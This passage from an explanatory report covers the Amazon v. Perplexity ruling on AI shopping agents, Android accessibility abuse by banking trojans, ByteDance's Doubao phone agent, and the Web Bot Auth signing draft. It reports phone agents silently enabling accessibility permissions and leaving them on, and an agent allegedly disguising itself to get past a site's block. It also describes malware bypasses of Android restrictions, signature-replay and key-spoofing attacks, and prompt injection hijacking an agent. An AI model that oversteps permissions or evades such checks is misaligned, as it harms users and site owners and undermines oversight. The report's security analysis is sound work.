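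A cloud provider would not necessarily lose. Its agent is still a tool and the user still sets the task, so one could say that the user is accessing the site with a borrowed computer. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman cites a copyright case about Cablevision, which offered its customers a video recorder that ran on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Goldman also cites a case that points the other way, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. As he reads the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software to run themselves but kept helping, for instance by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A provider whose agent runs on the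 user's machine might likewise become responsible if it gives enough ongoing help.

By drawing this distinction, the opinion gives developers a reason to run the agent in the user's own browser, where sites find it harder to recognise. A cloud agent is easier to identify because it connects from a data centre and may sign its requests.

### Amazon's case and the replies to it

Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct them. A shopper who types "find me a phone charger" does not decide which results to open or where to click. This argument does not require the Assistant to be a person, because Perplexity is a company and companies can break the CFAA. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung, who later joined the opinion, suggested that the user could be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers.

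The alleged disguise makes the complaint more serious because Amazon had refused access and could not enforce that refusal if Comet passed for Chrome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had blocked the Assistant. The panel did not resolve this because the answer would not change who accessed the site, so nobody has yet ruled on whether the disguise was lawful. Amazon's original complaint also invoked a separate CFAA provision on fraud, which Chesney's order did not address and Amazon did not press on appeal.

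Amazon says that apps that buy from other businesses for customers, such as food delivery apps ordering from restaurants or online travel agencies booking with airlines, should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part. A shop that bears the cost of returns and complaints can fairly claim some say over who places its orders. Security strengthens that claim, because every screenshot of a logged-in account gives Perplexity a copy of what the page shows. Amazon later called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

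The replies mostly object to Amazon's choice of law. EFF argues that users operate the tool and that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully people who build useful software. It says CFAA risk comes up frequently when it advises developers, even those who merely make tools that let others reach websites in new ways. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute also supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of both laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. HaystackID reports that after the ruling, the institute praised the refusal to stretch computer-crime law to cover tools that automate people's access to their own information. The point about people's own information is a good answer to the comparison with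 delivery apps, because an Amazon customer has an account at Amazon, while a delivery app has none at the restaurant.

Perplexity adds that Amazon's real worry is advertising, writing in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it does have a commercial interest in refusing a rival's. Perplexity also says in the post that Comet keeps login details only on the user's device, which addresses concerns about stolen passwords but not about screenshots.

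Amazon's evidence of danger did not persuade the panel. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity says that the expert said he could not fully reproduce the risks, and that it has addressed them. Amazon's declarations also claimed that the Assistant "may not select the best price" or delivery method, but the panel thought this harm to Amazon's business was too abstract. The panel was judging what Amazon had filed by early 2026, and better evidence could lead to a different decision.

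EFF and the ACLU have the stronger argument about the CFAA, because it is hard to defend a reading that could make shopping with an assistant a crime. They have a weaker answer to Amazon's claim that a site should be able to know when an agent is visiting and turn it away. Goldman thinks site owners need that power to fend off hostile attacks but will also claim more of it than they should.

### No right of entry

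The Ninth Circuit decided, on a preliminary record about one agent design, that Amazon was unlikely to prove one element of two statutory claims. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon's losses counted. The court also left open how much control over an agent would make its developer the one who accesses a site, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

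Some press accounts overstate the appeals court's August decision. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, says that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". But the panel considered only two statutes, and the BOTS Act, for example, still protects a ticket seller's purchase limits. A shop also does not need a statute to refuse a visitor. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) says the decision "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com", but the court only lifted an order that forbade it. The opinion does not require Amazon to let Comet in or to stop trying to detect it. Only legislation such as the AI AGENT Act would give an agent a right to enter.

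On 18 August, according to FindLaw, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. Since then Amazon has relied on its contracts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, and customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The panel had written in a footnote that its ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

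Contract claims can succeed after a CFAA claim has failed. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, in a dispute between the data company hiQ Labs and LinkedIn, that copying publicly available pages is not access "without authorization". According to Ropes & Gray, the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with hiQ owing $500,000 and subject to a permanent injunction. The firm also mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone else's property, including servers.

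Amazon's terms bind its customers most directly, though, and a customer is a much less attractive defendant than Perplexity. HaystackID cites Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt, who expects frustrated platforms to pursue users with demand letters and civil claims, as the recording industry once did. Amazon could also close customers' accounts. A person who sends an agent to a site that forbids agents may now carry more of the legal risk than the agent's developer.

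Perplexity still faces Amazon's lawsuit. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that, according to Constantin, accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the contradiction concerns whether those servers ever contact Amazon's directly, Amazon would be challenging the fact on which the August ruling most depends. The panel said a different record might lead to a different answer.

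## Accessibility interfaces and how malware came to use them

Google had to decide which software could act for Android users well before AI agents existed. An accessibility interface lets one program read the screen and press buttons in other programs, for people who cannot see or touch the screen. Criminals began using the same powers in malware, and since 2017 Google has tried a series of tests to keep them out.

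### What the interface allows

Android normally keeps apps apart, so a game cannot read what a banking app displays. The accessibility interface is an exception. A program that uses it, called an accessibility service, can ask to read the contents of the window in use, perform gestures, intercept key presses and take screenshots, according to Android Developers' *AccessibilityServiceInfo*.

*DVa* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Android accessibility services work. Once the user turns a service on in the phone's settings, Android sends it a message whenever something changes on the screen. The message contains the changed item and its place among everything else on display. The service can read the text and then press, scroll or type. It can also work the phone's general controls, such as returning to the home screen.

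A screen reader needs to read and operate other apps. When a blind person slides a finger across a grocery app, the screen reader has to identify the button under the finger, speak its name, and press it if the person confirms. A person who cannot use their hands may rely on a single switch, with software that highlights each button in turn. These tools have to work in every app, including those whose developers never considered blind customers, so Android gives them general access without requiring each app's cooperation.

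A banking trojan needs general access for much the same reason, since the bank will not cooperate with it either. The trojan uses accessibility messages to detect when the victim opens the banking app, reads the balance and any one-time code from the screen, and sends the money with a few simulated presses. The bank receives the transfer request from its own app on the customer's phone.

### The scale of the abuse

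Xu and colleagues collected 9,850 programs from August to December 2022 that requested accessibility access and that at least five antivirus engines had flagged as malware. They ran the programs on test phones that appeared to have about 37,000 popular apps installed, to see which apps each program would attack. They identified the targets of 4,291 programs, which together attacked 215 apps, including 159 banking apps. About 70% of the 4,291 also targeted a set of five authenticator apps, which generate login codes meant to protect an account after someone steals the password.

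The count of 9,850 probably includes some harmless software. The researchers manually checked ten programs with no identifiable target, and six were ordinary utilities such as file managers. Most of the other programs without a target had lost contact with their operators' servers, so some may well have had victims the researchers could not see.

An internal Google analysis from 2022, cited in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), ranked tricking people into enabling accessibility services as the second most damaging method of abuse that malware used. SRLabs reported in *When your phone gets sick* (2021) that most active banking trojans relied on the accessibility interface, and that it knew of no change to Android that would stop the abuse and keep the interface usable.

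New malware families have kept appearing. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* (2026) mentions two from December 2025. DroidLock steals personal data and then demands a ransom, and Albiriox gives attackers remote control of the phone. Zimperium's *BankBot-YNRK trojan reinforces mobile banking threats* describes a trojan that silences the phone and makes fraudulent transactions by itself. ThaiCERT's *ToxicPanda 2.0 Malware Uses VPN Permissions to Block Google Play* (2026) reports an August 2026 trojan with fake screens for 349 banking, cryptocurrency and payment apps.

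VPN Central's *PromptSpy* describes a trojan that combines accessibility access with calls to Google's Gemini model. The trojan's maker wrote the prompts in advance, and the model helps the trojan find its way around the screen and stay on many kinds of phone.

### Consent

At first, Android's main test was whether the user had agreed, which meant opening the settings, finding the service and accepting a warning about what it could do. Any app could ask, so the test did not exclude legitimate ones.

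Attackers gained accessibility access by disguising malware as other software. CERT Polska (2026), the Polish computer emergency team, analysed a trojan that arrived as a fake update and installed a component named "Google Play Services". Someone who sees a familiar name and believes the phone needs repairing has a sensible reason to press "Allow". Warnings also do less for people who depend on a screen reader, because they have to accept a warning to use the phone at all.

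Once a user grants accessibility access to a trojan, the trojan can press "Allow" on later requests itself. Zimperium's *Return of ClayRat* describes spyware that uses this access to switch off the Play Store, which also disables Google Play Protect, Android's malware scanner. Xu and colleagues found that 92% of the 9,850 programs they studied could stop the user from withdrawing the permission and 89% could disable device protection.

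Malware's use of accessibility interfaces matters for any law that makes access depend on the user's authorisation. Senator Warner's draft sensibly requires that the user be able to revoke an agent's authority. But on a phone, the user revokes a permission by pressing a button, and software that controls the screen can press "Back" before the user does.

App makers can still ask for consent in a way that software cannot imitate. Xu and colleagues describe how Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, requires customers to shake the phone to approve an unfamiliar accessibility service. The request appears on a screen that such services cannot operate. A fraudster could presumably still talk a victim into shaking the phone.

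### Asking developers for a reason

In late 2017 Google began to consider an app's purpose when deciding whether it could use accessibility access. It emailed developers whose apps requested the access, and 9to5Google printed the copy received by the developer of a battery-saving shortcut. Google wrote that apps should request the access only to help users with disabilities. It gave developers 30 days to explain to users how their apps did so, after which it might remove apps that had not complied from the Play Store.

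The developers of many popular apps could not have honestly given that explanation. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* lists LastPass, a password manager that used the interface to fill in logins, and Tasker, which lets people automate their phones. Android Central's *Accessibility Services* explains that Google had just built a separate interface for filling in forms, which LastPass could use instead. Tasker's users had no such alternative.

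Developers protested, partly over Google's own design. CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) points out that Google had just put a harmless new feature, detecting swipes on the fingerprint sensor, inside the accessibility interface. Under the new policy, only apps for disabled people could have used that feature.

Google softened its position. According to SecurityWeek, it asked developers to tell users why their apps needed the access and said the explanations would help it decide what to do. According to heise's *Android 17* (March 2026), Google apparently never carried out the 2017 threat. The threat would have done little to stop trojans, since it applied only to apps in the Play Store and most fraud malware comes from elsewhere.

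Google tried again in 2021 by letting developers mark a service as an "accessibility tool", starting with Android 12. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* reserves the label for apps whose primary purpose is to support people with disabilities, such as screen readers, switch controls, voice controls and Braille systems. Developers who use the label must name the disability their app addresses and the people it is for, and send Google a short video of the service in use. Antivirus apps, automation tools, assistants, launchers and password managers do not qualify.

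An app without the label could keep its access if its developer filled in a form and its users saw and accepted a separate explanation of what data it would collect. So the 2021 rule removed fewer legitimate apps than the 2017 threat would have. XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* still predicted that some developers would remove useful features to avoid the trouble.

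The policy now also covers AI agents. Google forbids apps without the label from using the interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". It still allows fixed rules that a person has written, so an app that reorders the same groceries every Friday may be allowed, while one that decides what the household needs may not. An accessibility tool may act autonomously if doing so serves its core purpose. Google says explicitly that a general voice assistant doesn't count as an accessibility tool just because it helps some people with motor impairments.

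### Where the app came from

Android 13, released in 2022, checks how an app was installed. Its Restricted Settings feature greys out the accessibility switch for sideloaded apps, meaning those installed from outside an official store.

The phone could not directly check where an app came from, so it inferred the source from the installation method. Stores used one method, and sideloaded apps normally used another. ThreatFabric's *Bypassing Android 13 Restrictions with SecuriDropper* (2023) reports that the company's researchers saw the weakness in 2022 and that criminals were selling a way around it by late 2023, with one seller charging $1,000 for a kit. The victim installs a harmless-looking app, which then installs the trojan using the stores' method. Android treats the trojan as a store app and lets the victim turn on its accessibility access.

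The restriction also affected legitimate software. The bug report *Installed apps cannot access notifications and Accessibility APIs on Android 13+* concerns Gadgetbridge, an open-source app that connects phones to smartwatches. The version from Google Play could access notifications, which Android restricts in the same way, but the version from F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, needed the user to type a command on a connected computer first. Installing the app through the method that official stores use would have avoided the restriction, and the criminals had found the same workaround.

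Google then moved the test to installation. 9to5Google reported in February 2024 that Google did so because over 95% of installations of the major fraud malware families came from browsers, messaging apps and similar sources. Play Protect now blocks an app from such a source if it requests access to accessibility services, text messages or notifications. In Singapore, the first trial country, it blocked nearly 900,000 installations, according to Google's *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India*. By the end of 2025 the system covered 185 markets, and Google counted 266 million blocked attempts that year, involving 872,000 different apps.

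The block probably prevents a good deal of fraud. But these large numbers count apps that requested a risky permission and came from a risky source, so some unknown share of the 266 million must be attempts to install something harmless.

### Advanced Protection Mode

The newest restriction relies on the 2021 label. Advanced Protection Mode, which Google introduced in 2025, turns on Android's strictest security settings with a single switch and is mainly for people who expect to be attacked. Android Authority reported in *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (February 2026) that, in a test version of Android, the mode refused accessibility access to any app not classed as an accessibility tool and revoked access that users had already granted to such apps.

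The change reached Android 17's second beta in March. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* describes a test with dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble. With the mode on, the testers could give dynamicSpot the access it needs on a phone running Android 16, but not on one running the beta.

The mode blocks access for apps like Tasker, some launchers, and password managers that still use the interface to find login fields. Some of the people who lose out are disabled. For someone with a tremor who has built a set of Tasker shortcuts, the shortcuts are in practice an assistive tool, but Tasker is an automation app, so that person has to choose between the shortcuts and the protection. The number of people affected is probably small for now because the mode is optional, and those who turn it on have chosen stricter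 protection.

Any software with the label keeps its access, so the protection the mode gives depends on which software is allowed to carry the label.

### Who checks the label

The phone itself does not check whether an app really helps disabled people. The label is a true-or-false entry in a file that the developer writes and ships inside the app. In the Android source code published by e Foundation, which makes an Android variant, the system reads that entry and assumes "false" if it is missing. For a time, a service might have been able to change its own label while running. Norman's *Removes isAccessibilityTool from dynamically-configurable properties* prevents this, so the label stays as the developer wrote it, even if the developer wrote it dishonestly.

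For apps in the Play Store, Google checks the label using the form and the video. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) states that Play will reject an app that claims the label falsely, and that Play Protect will block it on users' phones. The block matters because it also covers apps from outside the store, which no reviewer has seen.

Neither check is reliable. Xu and colleagues expect malware to get past the store's review, because the review is manual and happens when the developer submits the app. An app can be a real screen reader at review and load malicious code a month later. They also tested ten trojans on an Android 13 phone. Play Protect blocked eight, but allowed all eight after a trivial change to each file. Google has since strengthened the scanner, but ToxicPanda 2.0 now counters it by cutting the phone's connection to Google Play.

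App makers declare the label themselves, whether or not they distribute through the store. People check it in the store, but outside the store it is checked only if a scanner detects a false label. Advanced Protection Mode partly compensates by also limiting installation to trusted sources. Without that limit, a trojan's maker could get around the mode by changing one word in a file.

The biggest change since 2021 is that a false label has become more valuable. At first it mostly spared a developer some disclosure. Now it also lets a service act autonomously, keep working in Advanced Protection Mode, and see screens that other services can't. App makers can mark a login or payment page as sensitive, and Android then hides it from any service without the label. Few app makers did so at first. Xu and colleagues tested 11 authenticator apps on Android 14, and two hid their codes. Each new privilege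 Google attaches to the label gives developers more reason to fake it, while the phone still reads the same entry.

A label that software gives itself still gives honest developers a definite rule, and it lets Google remove an app for a false statement without having to prove that the app stole anything. But this works only where somebody checks the claim and can punish a lie. Otherwise, a platform learns about as much from the label as it does from a user-agent string.

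The equivalent interface on Windows, UI Automation, lets an ordinary program read and operate other ordinary programs' windows without special permission from the user. In July 2025 Akamai reported the first known malware to abuse it, a variant of a Brazilian banking trojan called Coyote, which used it to read the web address in the victim's browser and look for banks. Windows does slightly better than Android with programs that want to control windows with higher privileges. Such a program must declare this in its own file, as on Android, but Windows honours the declaration only if the program has a valid digital signature and sits in a protected folder. The signature shows who published the program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program helps disabled people, and a criminal with a stolen or bought certificate could have one too.

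### Phone agents and the Doubao dispute

An AI agent that works through other apps' screens needs the powers of a screen reader, and some phone makers gave their agents those powers through the existing accessibility interface. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese research institute's study of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying the user, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permission off after the task, but others left it on after the agent had ordered a ride.

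Google's ban on autonomous apps has little force in China, where the government blocks Google's services and each phone maker runs its own app store. Phone makers can also grant something stronger. When ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153 in December 2025, the phone gave it a permission normally reserved for the manufacturer's own system components, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. With it, Doubao could read the screen and tap in the background, whereas ordinary accessibility tools have to work in the foreground. The only test it had to pass was a business deal with the manufacturer. (Google's own screen automation for assistants, which the EU is opening to certified rivals, is a third route.)

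App makers reacted within days. Taobao, Alipay and several banks blocked the assistant. WeChat, the messaging app that many Chinese people also use for payments, closed unexpectedly or logged people out on the new phone. Its representative said that WeChat had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have been responsible. Sacks reports that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Trojans cause the same problem, but this agent came from a well-known company. Users also became worried after a video showed one person's bank balance appearing on other devices signed in to Doubao.

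ByteDance responded by switching off the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that pay rewards for activity. In September 2026 it released a consumer version with phone control still in beta (Ma, 2026, *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*). The release included the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers allow or forbid automation for a whole app, particular pages or particular actions.

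The protocol switched from opt-in to opt-out after its first 30 days, in mid-October. According to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), Doubao would at first operate only apps whose developers had agreed. It would then gradually extend to every app whose developer had not refused, starting with the lower-risk ones.

Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) counted 151 apps whose developers had refused by the end of the period on 14 October, and GeekPark counted 155 after that day's updates. Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounts for about 65 of them and Alibaba for 23. The list also includes large banks, the three main telecom operators, and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. People can still use all of these apps by hand on the phone.

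ByteDance's list gives no reasons for the refusals. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests reasons that vary by sector, such as private messages for social apps, disputed orders for shopping apps and cheating for games. Competition is the more obvious motive for the AI apps, since a rival's assistant would operate their product and keep the customer. A company like Tencent probably has both kinds of motive, since it has accounts to protect and a lot of traffic to lose.

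Chinese lawyers have been debating whether an agent with the user's permission also needs the platform's, the question in Amazon's case against Perplexity. 宁 (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reports on a seminar at Fudan University where most speakers treated the agent as the user's tool and thought that it didn't need the platform's permission for everyday tasks, with exceptions for payments and other sensitive matters. Several cited the Ninth Circuit's August ruling or EU competition rules in support. One lawyer, Chi Cheng, rejected both the view that getting round a block is always unlawful and the view that whatever the user wants is legitimate.

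Regulators have done less than either side might like. In December 2025, media reports claimed that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives over security and competition, but a source close to the matter denied it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). Industry contacts told Sacks that officials were watching the phone in use before deciding whether to step in. On 1 September 2026 the industry ministry licensed the consumer model, the NaviX Ultra, to connect to Chinese networks. The licence made it lawful to sell the phone but gave the assistant no right to enter anyone's app, as the refusals six weeks later show.

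State television's report *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (央视新闻, 2026) compares the protocol to robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers may copy. The comparison is hopeful, because robots.txt began as a proposal and became a standard, but the two also share a weakness. The protocol records what an app's developer wants, and ByteDance promises to respect it, but a trojan will ignore it, and so will an assistant whose maker has not signed up. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences interviewed for the report, thinks the protocol could help with a different problem, which is that platforms' security systems often treat an agent with a user's permission like malicious cheating software.

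Something like that may have happened in late September, when NaviX Ultra owners were logged out of Tencent's game Honor of Kings. Doubao's team said the assistant had not touched Tencent's games, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If the team is right, the game blocked people who were playing it themselves, because of other software on their phones.

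## Signed requests that show which agent is calling

A website has to identify who is responsible for a request from the request alone, because the program that sent it runs somewhere else, whereas a phone has a copy of the software it is checking. Sites have mostly relied on the name the program gives, the internet address it calls from, or a secret that both sides know.

### Names, addresses and shared secrets

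The name in a program's user-agent string is the weakest evidence of which agent is calling. DataDome counted millions of false names. Such counts depend on some other sign of which requests are genuine, so they probably miss the more careful impostors.

The User-Agent string also causes trouble for honest providers. An agent that runs on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, may have to call itself Chromium so that pages display properly, even though its provider wants sites to recognise it (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*). Site owners also address crawlers by name in robots.txt. A site may therefore block a well-behaved bot for something an impostor did under its name (Nottingham, 2026, *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*).

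Internet addresses are harder to fake, since a program that gives a false return address never receives the page. Many sites seem to compare a visitor's address with the list published by the bot's provider, which would explain why Anthropic's real page-fetcher got into most of the pages that had refused Chen and colleagues' imitation of it. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, and the cloud company can pass an address on to another customer. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses takes money, time and specialist knowledge. A bot that moves to new addresses loses its reputation, and one that shares an address can be penalised for what others using that address do.

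A provider could also agree on a secret with each site, as business partners do, but it would have to contact every site on the web before its agent could visit. If it gave them all the same secret, any site could pose as the agent to the others, and changing the secret would require telling every site.

A site that cannot identify an agent treats it like other automation. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a slide deck for a July standards meeting, describes agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems spend much of their effort finding automated visitors.

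### How a site checks a signature

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signed requests, replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The provider signs each request with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. Sites therefore do not have to hold a secret, and the provider does not have to contact them in advance.

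Cloudflare proposed the scheme in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a technical standards body, formed a working group that October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the group adopted the signature draft on 1 September 2026. The group is behind schedule, because the timetable in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* called for it to submit a finished specification in April.

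Under the September draft, a provider first publishes its public key in a small file, called a directory, at a reserved location on its own domain. Its agent then adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request:

- Signature-Agent gives the address where the provider publishes its keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. It also gives the time of signing, the expiry time, an identifier computed from the key, and the fixed tag "web-bot-auth".
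- Signature holds the signature itself.

The signature has to cover the provider's address and at least the domain of the site the agent is visiting. Covering the domain stops a recipe site from presenting a request it has received to a bank. The signature also covers everything in Signature-Input, so nobody can extend the expiry time undetected.

When the request arrives, the site (or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its visitors) reads the headers and looks for a stored copy of the key. If it doesn't have one, it fetches the directory from the address in Signature-Agent and picks out the key that matches the identifier. It then checks that the signature is valid for the request and has not expired. The site stores the key for a while so that it doesn't have to fetch the directory for every request.

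The site must record which address each key came from. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at its own address and visits a site, which stores the key. The impostor then sends a second request, signed with the same key, but names OpenAI's address. If the site searches its store by key alone, it finds a key that verifies the signature and records the visitor as OpenAI. OpenAI could not detect this, because the site never contacted OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

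A signature check can mark a request as verified, invalid, or unverified if the site could not get the key. An honest agent's request can be unverified because its provider's directory is down. Sites should then keep using stored keys, or an outage at one provider would lock its agents out everywhere. Checking is also risky for the site because it has to fetch a file from an address that the caller chose. An attacker could name an address inside the site's own network, so sites should refuse to fetch from private addresses and should limit the file's size and the time they spend on it.

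### A signature that lasts three hours

The example request in the draft fetches one page from one site. Its signature is valid from Unix time 1,700,000,000 to 1,700,011,111, a period of 3 hours, 5 minutes and 11 seconds. The signature covers the site's domain and the provider's address, which is the minimum.

Someone who sees this request can copy the three headers onto a different request to the same site. Until the signature expires, the site will accept the new request as coming from the agent, regardless of the page requested or the data sent. A scraper sending ten requests a second could make about 111,000 under the agent's name before then.

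Encryption hides the headers from an ordinary eavesdropper on the same wifi network. They are easiest to copy after decryption, for example by staff at a company that relays the site's traffic or by anyone who can read the site's logs.

The provider can make a copied signature less useful by making it expire sooner. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, nearly eight times as long as in their example. Cloudflare advises about one minute, according to Rijo, which would cut the scraper's 111,000 requests to 600. Some of the draft's test cases use signatures that last 36,500 days, about a century, so that the tests do not expire. A developer who copied them would make the problem much worse, and the draft warns against using them as a model.

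The provider can also sign more of the request. If the example's signature also covered the method (GET, which asks for a page) and the path (the part of the address after the domain), someone who copied it could only fetch the same page again. That is nearly harmless if anyone may read the page.

Agents that shop also send data, usually with POST requests. For example, an agent might add two tins of tomatoes to a cart and name the store branch in the query string, the part of the address after the question mark. The table shows what someone with a copy of the signature could send.

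| Parts signed, besides the provider's address | What a copy could be used for until it expires |
|---|---|
| Domain | Any request to the shop |
| Domain and method | Any POST to the shop, including a change of delivery address |
| Domain, method and path | A POST to the cart, with other goods or another branch |
| Domain, method, path, query string and body | The same two tins again |

The copier would still need a way into the customer's account, because the signature only shows which agent is calling. But a shop that relaxes its defences for a known agent would relax them for the copier too.

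To sign the body, the agent also computes a short fingerprint of the data, sends it as another header and signs that header. The draft does not require this, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and the extra step would slow down agents that send large files. That default is sensible for crawlers but poor for agents that place orders, so a shop would do well to require signed bodies from them.

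Even then, someone who copied the request could resend it unchanged. To stop this, the agent can include a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the site can refuse any nonce it has already seen. A large site would need all its servers to share one up-to-date record of used nonces. The draft lets each site decide whether to check nonces. Cloudflare does not check them and relies on short signature lifetimes instead.

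A stolen private key is far worse than a copied signature because the thief can sign anything with it. The provider can only remove the key from its directory and publish a new one, and each site keeps accepting the old key until its stored copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, copies expire after a day, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the provider removes it.

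### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone signed the covered parts of the request with the private key that matches a public key published at a particular address. Fetching the key directory over an encrypted connection shows that whoever controls the address vouches for the key. Meunier and Major state that these checks do not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

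An impostor can register a domain that looks like a well-known provider's, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The site will correctly find the signature valid for that domain, but taking this as proof that the request came from the real provider is like trusting a lookalike web address in a fraudulent email. A signature also remains valid when prompt injection has taken over the agent.

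Vendors sometimes promise more than a signature can prove. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents to use, said when it announced its support for the scheme that it would be able to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. Browserbase can vouch for its customers if it vets them, but the signature proves only that the assurance comes from Browserbase.

An operator can also abandon an address that has a bad reputation and switch to a new one. The protocol doesn't prevent this, because its designers wrote it for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A list of blocked addresses therefore does little against a determined scraper, which can get a new address for the price of a domain name. A list of admitted addresses works much better, because an impostor can't get onto it by changing its address.

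Signatures also work better for agents that run on a provider's servers, where the provider can guard the private key. If the key is inside software on users' computers, anyone who takes the software apart can get it. Giving each copy its own key would avoid this, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. A provider could instead have each copy send its requests to a central server for signing, but the provider would then learn which sites each user visits. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling favoured Comet because it works from the user's machine, but that also makes agents like it among the hardest to identify by signature.

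### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests. Google has begun signing some requests from Google-Agent, which visits pages when a user asks it to. Google calls this experimental and still advises sites to rely mainly on IP addresses. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its cloud service for running agents. Rijo reports that Amazon uses one key for the whole service and plans separate keys for customers. For now, a site that checks the signature can tell that an agent runs on Amazon's service, but not which company built it.

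Sites usually leave signature checks to the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel all offer this service. According to *web-bot-auth* (Elimelech 2026), a guide by a search consultant, Amazon's firewall admits verified AI agents by default. As of March, Cloudflare accepted only one signing algorithm, although the draft allows others, so an agent could follow the draft and still fail Cloudflare's check. Visa and Mastercard have built payment protocols on the same signatures.

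In March, most crawlers did not sign their requests, including Google's and Microsoft's main search crawlers. A site that refused unsigned bots would have disappeared from search results, so for now a signature can help an agent gain access, but a site can hardly require one from every visitor. Under the draft, a missing signature is not grounds for suspicion, since most requests from people are unsigned too.

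### Verified bots, signed agents and agent cards

In August 2025 Cloudflare created a class for "signed agents", separate from its older list of "verified bots". Lee, in *The age of agents*, distinguishes the two by who directs them. A crawler does one repetitive job for the company that owns it, while a signed agent takes direction from users and runs in a cloud browser that signs its requests. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

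Cloudflare stopped treating signed agents as a separate class on 1 July 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, they now count as Verified, and the labels "Direct" and "Intermediary" mark the old distinction. A Direct bot is one that only its operator can send out, like a search engine's crawler. An Intermediary is a service that many different users can direct. To be Verified, a bot of either kind must identify itself honestly and must not abuse its access, for example by ignoring robots.txt. A signature is optional, since a bot can also identify itself with a published address list or a domain name that matches its address. A site that admits Verified bots therefore still relies partly on the older methods.

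Cloudflare says that an Intermediary creates "transitive trust", meaning that a site may trust the company running the service without trusting everyone who uses it. If one customer of a cloud browser tests stolen passwords, the site sees the same signature it sees for the other customers, so blocking that signature blocks them all. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that since November a site can use a hashed user ID, a code computed from the ID that does not reveal it, to act against a single account behind a shared agent. The code lets a site tell customers apart but does not prove that a customer asked for anything.

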